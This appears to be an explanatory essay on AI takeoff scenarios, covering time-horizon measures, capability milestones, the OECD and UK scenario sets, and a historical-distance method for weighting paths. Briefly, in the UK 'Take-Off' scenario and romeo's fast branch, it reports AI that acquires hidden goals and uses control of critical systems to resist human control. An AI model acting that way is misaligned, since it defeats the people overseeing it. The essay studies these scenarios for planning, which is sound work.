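# AI takeoff scenarios as capability paths, and probabilities drawn from historical analogy

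## Takeoff, scenarios and probabilities: the background

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in key work to ability far beyond it. Most of the debate is about whether this would take weeks, years or decades, and whether it will happen at all. Researchers, companies and governments describe possible takeoffs in scenarios, and some of them attach probabilities, which usually come from expert judgment or mathematical models of AI research. Probabilities could also come from history, by giving more weight to scenarios that resemble past events. Investment researchers have a formal procedure for doing this with economic scenarios. No published study appears to have applied it to an AI takeoff, and whether it would work there depends first on what a takeoff is and how one writes it down.

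### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

The classic measure of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time it takes to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI here means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same definition. But both endpoints are imprecise, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. If two forecasters expect superintelligence on the same date, the one with the less demanding definition of AGI will report a longer takeoff, because they count from an earlier date.

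One way to define the start and end of a takeoff is to use capability milestones, which are stated, checkable levels of AI ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of them. An Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the project's human researchers obsolete too. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or surpasses the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. An Artificial Superintelligence beats the best humans by twice the margin by which those humans beat the median professional. Takeoff speed is then the time between two milestones. For example, the same group's scenario *AI 2027* goes from full coding automation to superintelligence in a single year, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

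The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is only partly checkable, because no company is likely to face exactly that choice and outsiders would have to infer the answer.

Cotra prefers to look at the outside world, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI automates all the intellectual work in these fields by 2028, how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years or so, would each calendar year then bring? On a fast-takeoff view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slow-takeoff view, the feedback loop is more gradual because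 it also has to pass through the physical world (robots, factories, chip plants), but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI expect neither, and instead think automated research will speed progress up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

Economic output is another real-world yardstick. Cotra notes that Paul Christiano used it in an influential 2018 essay on takeoff speeds.

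These measures can give different results for the same events, so a claim that takeoff is "fast" needs to specify what is changing quickly. On Cotra's fast view, physical technology hardly improves during the software explosion, so someone tracking milestones inside AI companies would see a rapid takeoff while someone watching factories would see very little change.

### Time horizon

Milestones are also far apart, so tracking AI progress between them requires a quantity that changes continuously. The most widely used is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,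 and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the crossing point was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the task, not how long GPT-5 could work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. GPT-5's success rate also varied between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

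A forty-hour working week is a little over four doublings from GPT-5's time horizon, and frontier models have now covered that distance. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR estimated that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

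The measure is noisy and overstates what the models can do. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, was 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. That interval is almost four doublings wide, about as much as the trend covers in a year. METR has since added longer tasks and tasks that call for judgment. The models did worse on the judgment tasks. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

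Figures from real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. That estimate puts the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own research at a few hours, compared with a week on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the gap is also widening. If so, a doubling on METR's chart means less than a doubling in practice, and time horizon is best read as an index of capability, with the "weeks" and "years" taken loosely.

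### Forecasts and planning scenarios

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, with a probability attached. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of getting there in under three years. The group's model had given 26% and 43%, but Lifland used his judgment to raise both, mainly because the model left out the automation of hardware production and of the wider economy. Forecasts can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the group has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

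A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and it need not have a probability. Governments mostly write scenarios without probabilities, and use them to test whether a policy would hold up under different conditions. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes its five scenarios as a tool for finding a resilient course of action and adds, "They are not predictions." Sarma and colleagues justify the practice by comparing it to defence planning. Military planners may disagree about how likely a contingency is, but they prepare a response without waiting to agree. They pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding.

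### One end, two paths

The UK government's newer *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios into three groups, according to whether AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or "taken off". The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios, which likewise range from stalled to accelerated progress. The British grouping depends on the state of AI in a single year. A scenario that gives only a final or average condition describes an end state. A path gives values or milestones for several successive periods or stages, so it preserves the order of events.

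Two hypothetical paths show how much the order of slow and fast stages matters. Both start from a time horizon of one working week and go through 7.7 doublings over three one-year stages. The late path has 1, 2 and 4.7 doublings in successive stages, and the early path has the same stages in reverse order.

| Time horizon, in human working time | Start | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
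|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late path (1, 2, 4.7) | 1 week | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | about 4 years |
| Early path (4.7, 2, 1) | 1 week | 26 weeks | about 2 years | about 4 years |

Both paths reach the same end state and average about 2.6 doublings a year, somewhat below the recent pace of 3.3. A scenario that specified only the end state or the average would fit both.

If a government needs eighteen months to pass a law and staff an agency, and it starts today, the agency will open when AI systems can do four-week tasks on the late path, or year-long tasks on the early path. On the early path, the rules the law's drafters had in mind will probably be obsolete by then.

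Suppose instead that the government waits for a signal before acting. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners tie their reassessments to observable events, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. If the trigger is set at four-week projects and growth is steady within each year, the early path reaches it after about five months and the late path after eighteen. Getting from the trigger to a horizon of 26 weeks then takes about seven months on the early path and about ten on the late one. Most of the late path's extra time comes before the trigger, so a government that does nothing until then has only about three more months to act on the late path than on the early one.

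On the late path, a laboratory has two years to test safeguards on systems that change fairly slowly. Within the next twelve months, those safeguards have to work on systems with a horizon 26 times as long. After two years of slow change, managers may also believe that such a jump will never come. On the early path, the jump comes in the first year, and the laboratory must handle it with the methods it already has. It then has two slower years to fix problems, provided that the first year did no irreparable damage.

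### From paths to weights

If the order of events matters this much, it would help to know which order is more likely. The investment procedure comes from Kritzman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio Choice with Path-Dependent Scenarios*, who wanted probabilities for economic scenarios. For an AI takeoff the corresponding steps would be these:

1. Write each scenario as a path, with a value for every stage.
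2. Compare each path with what has happened before, using a statistical distance that measures how unusual the path is by the standards of past experience.
3. Turn similarity into weights, so that a path closer to past experience gets a larger share of the probability.

Kritzman and colleagues applied their procedure to the recession that followed the outbreak of Covid-19. They described several three-year paths for the economy and compared them with historical data. A U-shaped recession was the most probable, at 30%, followed by V-shaped recoveries at around 20% each and stagflation at 16%. A deep depression and a W-shaped recession were the least probable. They expected disagreement because the crisis was so unprecedented, and offered the numbers as an objective baseline for debate.

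A weight in this sense is a relative probability within a chosen set of paths. The 30% for a U-shaped recession is its share of the probability divided among the listed paths, and any path missing from the list gets none.

Planners have reason to weight the paths by probability because they cannot afford to prepare for all of them. Their choices depend on probabilities even if nobody states them. Suppose an emergency measure costs 10 units now, averts 40 units of damage on the early path and is useless on the late path. It is worth buying if the early path has a probability above one in four. A planner who declines it has in effect judged the probability to be lower, or has found a better use for the money.

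The defence planners' approach of preparing without agreed probabilities helps to some extent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator TheZvi applies a similar standard to AI, under which a plan is bad if it needs more time than a very fast 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. But a plan that covers both cases costs more than a plan for one, and somebody still has to decide how much to spend on each.

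Probabilities for takeoff scenarios would ordinarily come from counting past cases, but nobody has yet seen an AI takeoff run its course, although one may be starting. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted their research and rarely did it alone. OpenAI also reports that humans remain central to its research.

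Models of AI research can fill the gap, but their builders admit that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses, and the outputs can change a lot within a few months. In August 2026, the most aggressive forecast in the AI Futures Project put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that by November they all thought it likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and that they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The biggest single reason for the change was METR's findings at Anthropic, which implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speedup by that month below 4%.

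Forecasters should change their minds on strong evidence, but swings of that size help explain the appeal of the historical record, which does not change between August and November and which anyone can use to redo the calculation. Sarma and colleagues write that historical analogies are of limited value because AGI is unprecedented. The procedure of Kritzman and colleagues only partly answers that objection, because it compares a path with past paths and ignores what causes them.

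## How an AI takeoff is written as a path

The procedure of Kritzman and colleagues requires each path to be a short list of numbers, one per stage, and every path in a set has to use the same variable and the same stages. Most accounts of an AI takeoff are stories, so somebody who wants to write one as a path has to choose what to measure, how to divide up the time, which milestones to mark, how far apart to put them, and where events could go more than one way. Two people who expect much the same future can write different paths because they make different choices.

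### What to measure, and over what stages

Time horizon is a convenient variable because it is a single number that forecasters can tie to milestones. One method in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a study behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extends METR's trend until AI can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no deliberate slowdown and no major disruption of supply chains. Any probability for a path built on this forecast depends on the same assumptions.

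A takeoff path can look different when it is measured in economic variables. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a forum post by romeo (2025), names two of the three periods before takeoff after AI's share of the economy. By late 2028 in this scenario, the four largest AI companies together earn more than $1 trillion a year, about 1% of world output, but AI does over 10% of the work that made up the 2024 economy. The figures differ because an AI agent costs about $1.50 an hour and does work for which people used to earn between $15 and $150. A path measured in revenue would show about a tenth as much change as one measured in tasks.

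A scenario can also track several variables at once, as those from the OECD and the UK government do. This captures uneven progress, such as AI that writes excellent software but controls robots badly, but comparing the scenario with history then requires a past record for every variable.

The next choice is the length of the stages. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. The early periods last several months each, while the milestones of 2027 are dated to the month. romeo uses half-year stages.

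Stages of equal length are easy to compare, but a fast takeoff can fit inside one of them. *AI 2027* describes AI going from automating coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Dividing the scenario into calendar years would put these milestones in the same stage and lose their order. Monthly stages would preserve the order, but comparing them with past technologies would require monthly records, and few exist.

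### Milestones and the gaps between them

Milestones can also mark where each stage begins and ends, so that a stage lasts as long as it takes to get from one milestone to the next. An early quantitative example is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson started the takeoff when AI could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ended it when AI could readily do 100%.

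In Davidson's model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the "effective compute" of the largest training run, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it adds to the labour improving chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI takes over still more tasks. The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of tasks than 20%, and on how quickly this feedback loop increases effective compute. These thresholds are exact in the model, but the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do is hard to observe in practice.

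The milestones in *AI 2027* are closer to something one could check, because they are jobs at an AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define four:

- A superhuman coder needs only 5% of the company's computing power to run 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers. Each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
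- A superintelligent AI researcher beats the best human researchers by twice the margin by which they beat the company's median researcher.
- Artificial superintelligence has a lead of that size in every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need to cross each gap with no help from AI and no additional computing power for training. They then estimate how much AI speeds up research at the start and end of the gap, and a simulation converts these estimates into calendar time.

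| Step | Human researchers alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Time taken in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1 month |

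The human-only medians add up to about 118 years, and the scenario fits them into nine months, so the argument depends mostly on the speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the first speed-up at only fivefold because, although a superhuman coder might make coding about 100 times faster, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. They base the 25-fold speed-up mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

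The estimates are very uncertain. For the step from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, the 80% interval for how long human researchers alone would take runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the simulation gives a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a median of 0.3 years, while four forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimate 0.55.

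A path written as gaps between milestones can start earlier or later without changing the gaps. When the AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025, the new model's date for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's. Someone who accepted the later date could still keep the gaps of five months, three months and one month. However, the date and the speed are not fully independent, since a takeoff that starts later will probably have more computing power available.

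The project has since used a slower example, in which a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field (TED-AI). That is twice as long as the nine months in *AI 2027*, and it ends at a less advanced stage, short of superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis of a possible pause in AI development, uses this 18-month takeoff.

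A path specifies how capability changes between the start and end of a takeoff. Gan measures this with an index that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a given amount of it produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. The index then takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1. After nine months, halfway through the takeoff, the index is at about 0.18, so an observer who assumed steady progress would expect the whole takeoff to last more than four years. Gan chose these numbers for illustration and also runs a version that lasts 36 months.

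### Where a path divides

*AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", that start from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome.

In romeo's scenario, the path splits in 2032, when AI reaches the superhuman coder milestone, and the branch depends on what kind of AI comes next. On the fast branch, the coders already have good judgment about research. After one more month of improvement, they fully automate AI research and help invent algorithms that learn from as little data as a brain does, and superintelligence follows within a few months. On the slow branch, AI learns continually from use, so the supply of data limits its progress, and superintelligence is about 18 months away.

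The branches also differ in their politics. On the fast branch, the United States leads and loses control of its AI. On the slow branch, China has time to turn its existing lead in robots into a lead in computing power, and it keeps control of its AI. romeo attributes this pairing of country and outcome to the speed of takeoff, and warns that it does not mean China is more likely to prevent an AI takeover. Evidence for a fast takeoff supports the fast branch's politics only to the extent that romeo is right about how speed and politics are linked.

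In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built scenarios from two variables: whether automated research leads to rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. They wrote five core scenarios and split each into two paths, for a total of ten endings.

Branches simplify the arithmetic because paths share everything up to the point where they divide. If a superhuman coder has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, and the fast branch has a 40% chance after that, the fast path as a whole has a 20% chance. New evidence about the coder changes only the 50%, unless it also bears on what happens next.

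Some branches depend on a policy decision, which makes their probability harder to estimate. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Records of how technologies improve would be of little use in estimating its probability. Past agreements between rivals are more relevant, and Gan mentions nuclear arms control and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

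Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts like these. They argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a probability alone how their own choices would change the outcome.

### The OECD's four paths to 2030

The scenario set closest to what the investment procedure needs comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths, each with a numerical rule and a historical analogue. It uses information available up to October 2025.

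Nine indicators describe AI capability, each on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
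| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If progress stalls, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best of 2025 but is easier to use and better integrated into other products. If it slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, but still struggles to learn new skills after its release. If it continues, the five years to 2030 bring as much change as the previous five, and AI can carry out many month-long professional projects that are entirely digital. If it accelerates, AI matches people in most or all cognitive abilities and pursues broad goals on its own, but robots still lag behind human workers in most jobs.

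Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants in which some abilities pull ahead or fall behind. "Forgetful AI", for example, has most of the third path's abilities but a poor memory, which also limits its social skills and problem solving.

These scores describe an end state, and the paths come from a separate extrapolation of time horizon. For software tasks, the extrapolation starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

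| Path | Rule for time horizon | Software horizon in mid-2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at double the current horizon | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than 1 month | DNA sequencing |

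The rules determine the order of events as well as the endpoint. If the first doubling takes seven months, the next four take 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and 20 months on the slowing path, and 6.3, 5.7, 5.1 and 4.6 months on the accelerating path.

Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at 43,830 minutes, which they call roughly one month, so they are counting 24-hour days. Their "24 days" of work is 576 hours, or more than 14 forty-hour weeks, and their "2 days" is slightly more than one working week. METR estimates that frontier models had reached about a work week by November 2026, close to the level that the slowing path gives for mid-2030. All these figures are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, Hobbs and colleagues expect horizons five to ten times shorter.

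The path also depends heavily on which task is measured. If doubling times stay the same, AI's time horizon reaches 24 days in software by mid-2030, but only 2 days in controlling a simulated robot arm and about 1 day in driving a car without human intervention. Driving has a doubling time of about 20 months, so a path based on it would show much slower progress in the same world.

The accelerating path, in which each doubling is 10% faster than the last, is the most sensitive to its rule. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary and show that the scenario arrives in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

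If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the series 7 + 6.3 + 5.7 + … adds up to 70 months even with infinitely many doublings, so the rule gives an infinite time horizon in 2031. This can be read as AI that succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, but beyond that point the time horizon no longer measures anything.

Both of the OECD's measures stop too early to follow a takeoff, because the indicators top out at human level and the extrapolation ends at one month. The accelerating path reaches human level on seven of the nine indicators in 2030, which is about where a takeoff would start. Only a variant called "Superintelligence" goes further, and Hobbs and colleagues write just ">5" for its cognitive indicators. To cover the takeoff, a path would need a variable that keeps rising past human level, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland's research speed-up.

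The analogues resemble the paths in the shapes of their curves and, more loosely, in the reasons for those shapes. Airliner speeds increased rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Researchers discovered many antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s, but discovery slowed once they had found the easy ones. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

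Hobbs and colleagues describe each analogue in a sentence or two and do not use it in any calculation. They give only one example per path, which is too few to estimate probabilities. One technology that stalled and one that accelerated show that both can happen, but not which happens more often.

### The UK government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science published the UK government's newer set of scenarios in June 2026. The set focuses less on how capability changes over time than on what else changes with it. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six "critical uncertainties". One of these, distribution, is how widely the ability to develop and use leading AI is spread.

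| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, equally capable AI pushes unemployment to recession levels. A path must therefore record more than capability to distinguish these two scenarios. In Take-Off, automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI has also acquired hidden goals in training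 and uses its control of critical systems to resist human control.

The low end of the British scenarios is higher than the OECD's. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026, so no British scenario corresponds to the OECD's stall. In both low-capability British scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, whereas the OECD's slowdown starts after 2025. The British scenarios were written with several more months of evidence available, including METR's 12-hour estimate from February 2026. The two sets are not wholly independent, since Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the outside experts thanked for reviews and advice on the British scenarios.

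For its original 2023 scenarios, the office started from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because the experts chose for variety, there is no reason to think the five scenarios are equally likely, or that they include the most likely of the 32. The 2026 version rewrote all the scenarios, replaced some of the themes and made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty.

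### Why neither body gives probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues write that the uncertainties make it difficult to forecast accurately or assign likelihoods. They interviewed nine technical experts, who had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. The capability levels the experts expected for 2030 match the slowing and continuing paths, but all of them considered a wide range plausible. Some thought that even superintelligence was plausible by 2030, and others doubted that AI would match people within decades. This amounts to a rough ranking, with the two middle paths ahead of the extremes, but Hobbs and colleagues do not assign numbers to it.

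The British authors say that likelihoods are outside the scope of their work. They distinguish risk from uncertainty, and argue that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve uncertainty. Their scenarios also overlap, since they expect the real future to include elements of each or to move from one to another, so 100% cannot be divided among the scenarios. It could still be divided among the three capability groups, which are mutually exclusive.

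The scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for Take-Off would therefore assume that the government does not act, even though the office publishes the scenarios in the hope that it will.

These are good reasons not to print a number beside each scenario, but planners still have to judge how much weight to give each one. The British report says that the Department of Health and Social Care took advanced AI as a baseline assumption in its own planning and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department reasoned that health policy should consider how the country deploys and governs advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. For planning purposes, this gave Slow Burn and Open Frontier a weight of zero. That may be sensible, but an explicit probability would have been easier to challenge.

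### Is a long chain of steps too improbable?

A path can be much less likely than any of its steps, even if it looks convincing because each step follows naturally from the last. Suppose a takeoff needs four steps: AI automates coding, automates AI research, far surpasses the best researchers, and finally surpasses people at everything. If each step has an 80% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%.

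Adding details to a scenario makes it less probable, but people tend to overlook this. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. Other forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. They gave the longer story a higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. Scenario writers may make the same mistake when they add details to make a story vivid.

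The 41% is correct if each 80% is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If each 80% is instead the chance of a step considered by itself, multiplying works only when the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

The steps of a takeoff are probably not independent, because the same obstacles could block several of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that most barriers that would rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also rule out a superhuman coder that year, so if the coder arrives, most of those barriers were absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an obstacle that blocks all four steps, and that otherwise each step independently has an 89% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all four is 56%, compared with 41% if the steps were independent.

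Correlation between the steps also raises the chance that none of them happens, from about 0.2% to 10% in the same example. Shared obstacles make both a complete takeoff and a complete failure more likely, and make it less likely that AI gets partway and stops.

Milestones can also overlap by definition. An AI that is better than people at every cognitive task is already better at coding and AI research. The probability of reaching all four milestones is then the same as the probability of reaching the last one, so listing the first three doesn't make the path less probable. The path's other details, such as exact dates and the companies and countries involved, do lower its probability.

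Another reply is that a detailed path stands for a family of similar ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as one of many possible futures. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The chance that every event happens in the month they gave is practically zero, as it is for any equally detailed scenario, including one in which little happens, but a family of similar paths can be much more likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by April 2028.

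The details of a scenario can change without affecting the family. After writing the 2032 scenario, romeo decided that China would probably take longer to master advanced chip-making machines than in the story, but the story's two takeoff speeds can stay as they are. This defence only works if the author states the limits of the family beforehand. Otherwise almost any fast takeoff could count as a success for *AI 2027*, and almost any delay could be dismissed as a minor difference.

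Slow paths are also chains of conditions. For progress to stall as the OECD describes, existing methods must reach their limits and researchers must fail to find an innovation comparable to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The objection therefore lowers the absolute probability of every detailed path, fast or slow, and gives no general reason to favour slow ones.

No list of detailed paths is complete, which counts against reading the weights as absolute probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their four paths do not cover every plausible future. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. None of their four rules produces that path, so it would get no weight, even if past technologies had often followed the same course.

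## Scoring a path by its distance from past experience

Investors who plan with scenarios have usually chosen the probabilities by judgment. *Enhanced Scenario Analysis* (Czasonis, Kritzman and colleagues, 2020) proposed calculating them from economic history. It described each scenario by one value per variable, such as average growth and average inflation, and used a statistical distance to estimate how likely the scenario was. Kritzman and colleagues later kept the distance but replaced the single values with paths. The idea came from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, which had adapted the earlier technique for its own planning in 2019, according to *Scenario analysis tool predicts U-shape* (2020).

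To show the difference, Kritzman and colleagues searched US growth figures from 1929 to 2019 for the three-year periods most like 2006–2008, their dates for the global financial crisis. Searching by three-year average and searching year by year found different periods, and the year-by-year matches looked much more like the crisis. But this is weak evidence that paths give better probabilities, because the year-by-year search selects periods for that resemblance.

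### The calculation

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write each scenario as a list of numbers, x. With two variables over three years, x has six entries: growth in each year and inflation in each year.
2. Choose an anchor, g, which is the path from which to measure distances. It has the same six entries and is usually the most recent stretch of history.
3. From the historical record, estimate a covariance matrix, C. This is a table of how much each entry usually changes from one historical path to the next, and how far the changes in any two entries go together.
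4. Calculate the distance between scenario and anchor: d = (x − g)′ C⁻¹ (x − g).
5. Convert the distance into a likelihood, e^(−d/2).
6. Divide each scenario's likelihood by the total for all the scenarios, so that the results add up to 100%.

The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1927. For one variable at one stage, d is the square of the gap between the scenario and the anchor, measured in standard deviations. If growth usually changes by about 2 percentage points, and a scenario has growth 4 points below the anchor, the gap is two standard deviations and d is 4.

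With several entries, x − g is a column of gaps, and the prime mark turns it into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. Multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, takes the place of dividing by the variance and also corrects for entries that tend to move together. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) uses the square root of d, which can be read as the number of standard deviations between the two sets of values.

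Because of this correction, an unusual combination can be far from the anchor even if neither value is extreme. Suppose changes in short-term and long-term interest rates each have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For two variables with correlation r and gaps of u and v standard deviations, the formula becomes d = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

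| Short-term rate, compared with anchor | Long-term rate, compared with anchor | d | Likelihood, e^(−d/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher | 1 point higher | 1.1 | 0.57 |
| 1 point higher | 1 point lower | 10 | 0.007 |
| 3 points higher | 3 points higher | 10 | 0.007 |

A one-point rise in one rate and a one-point fall in the other are each unremarkable, but together they are as far from the anchor as a three-point rise in both rates.

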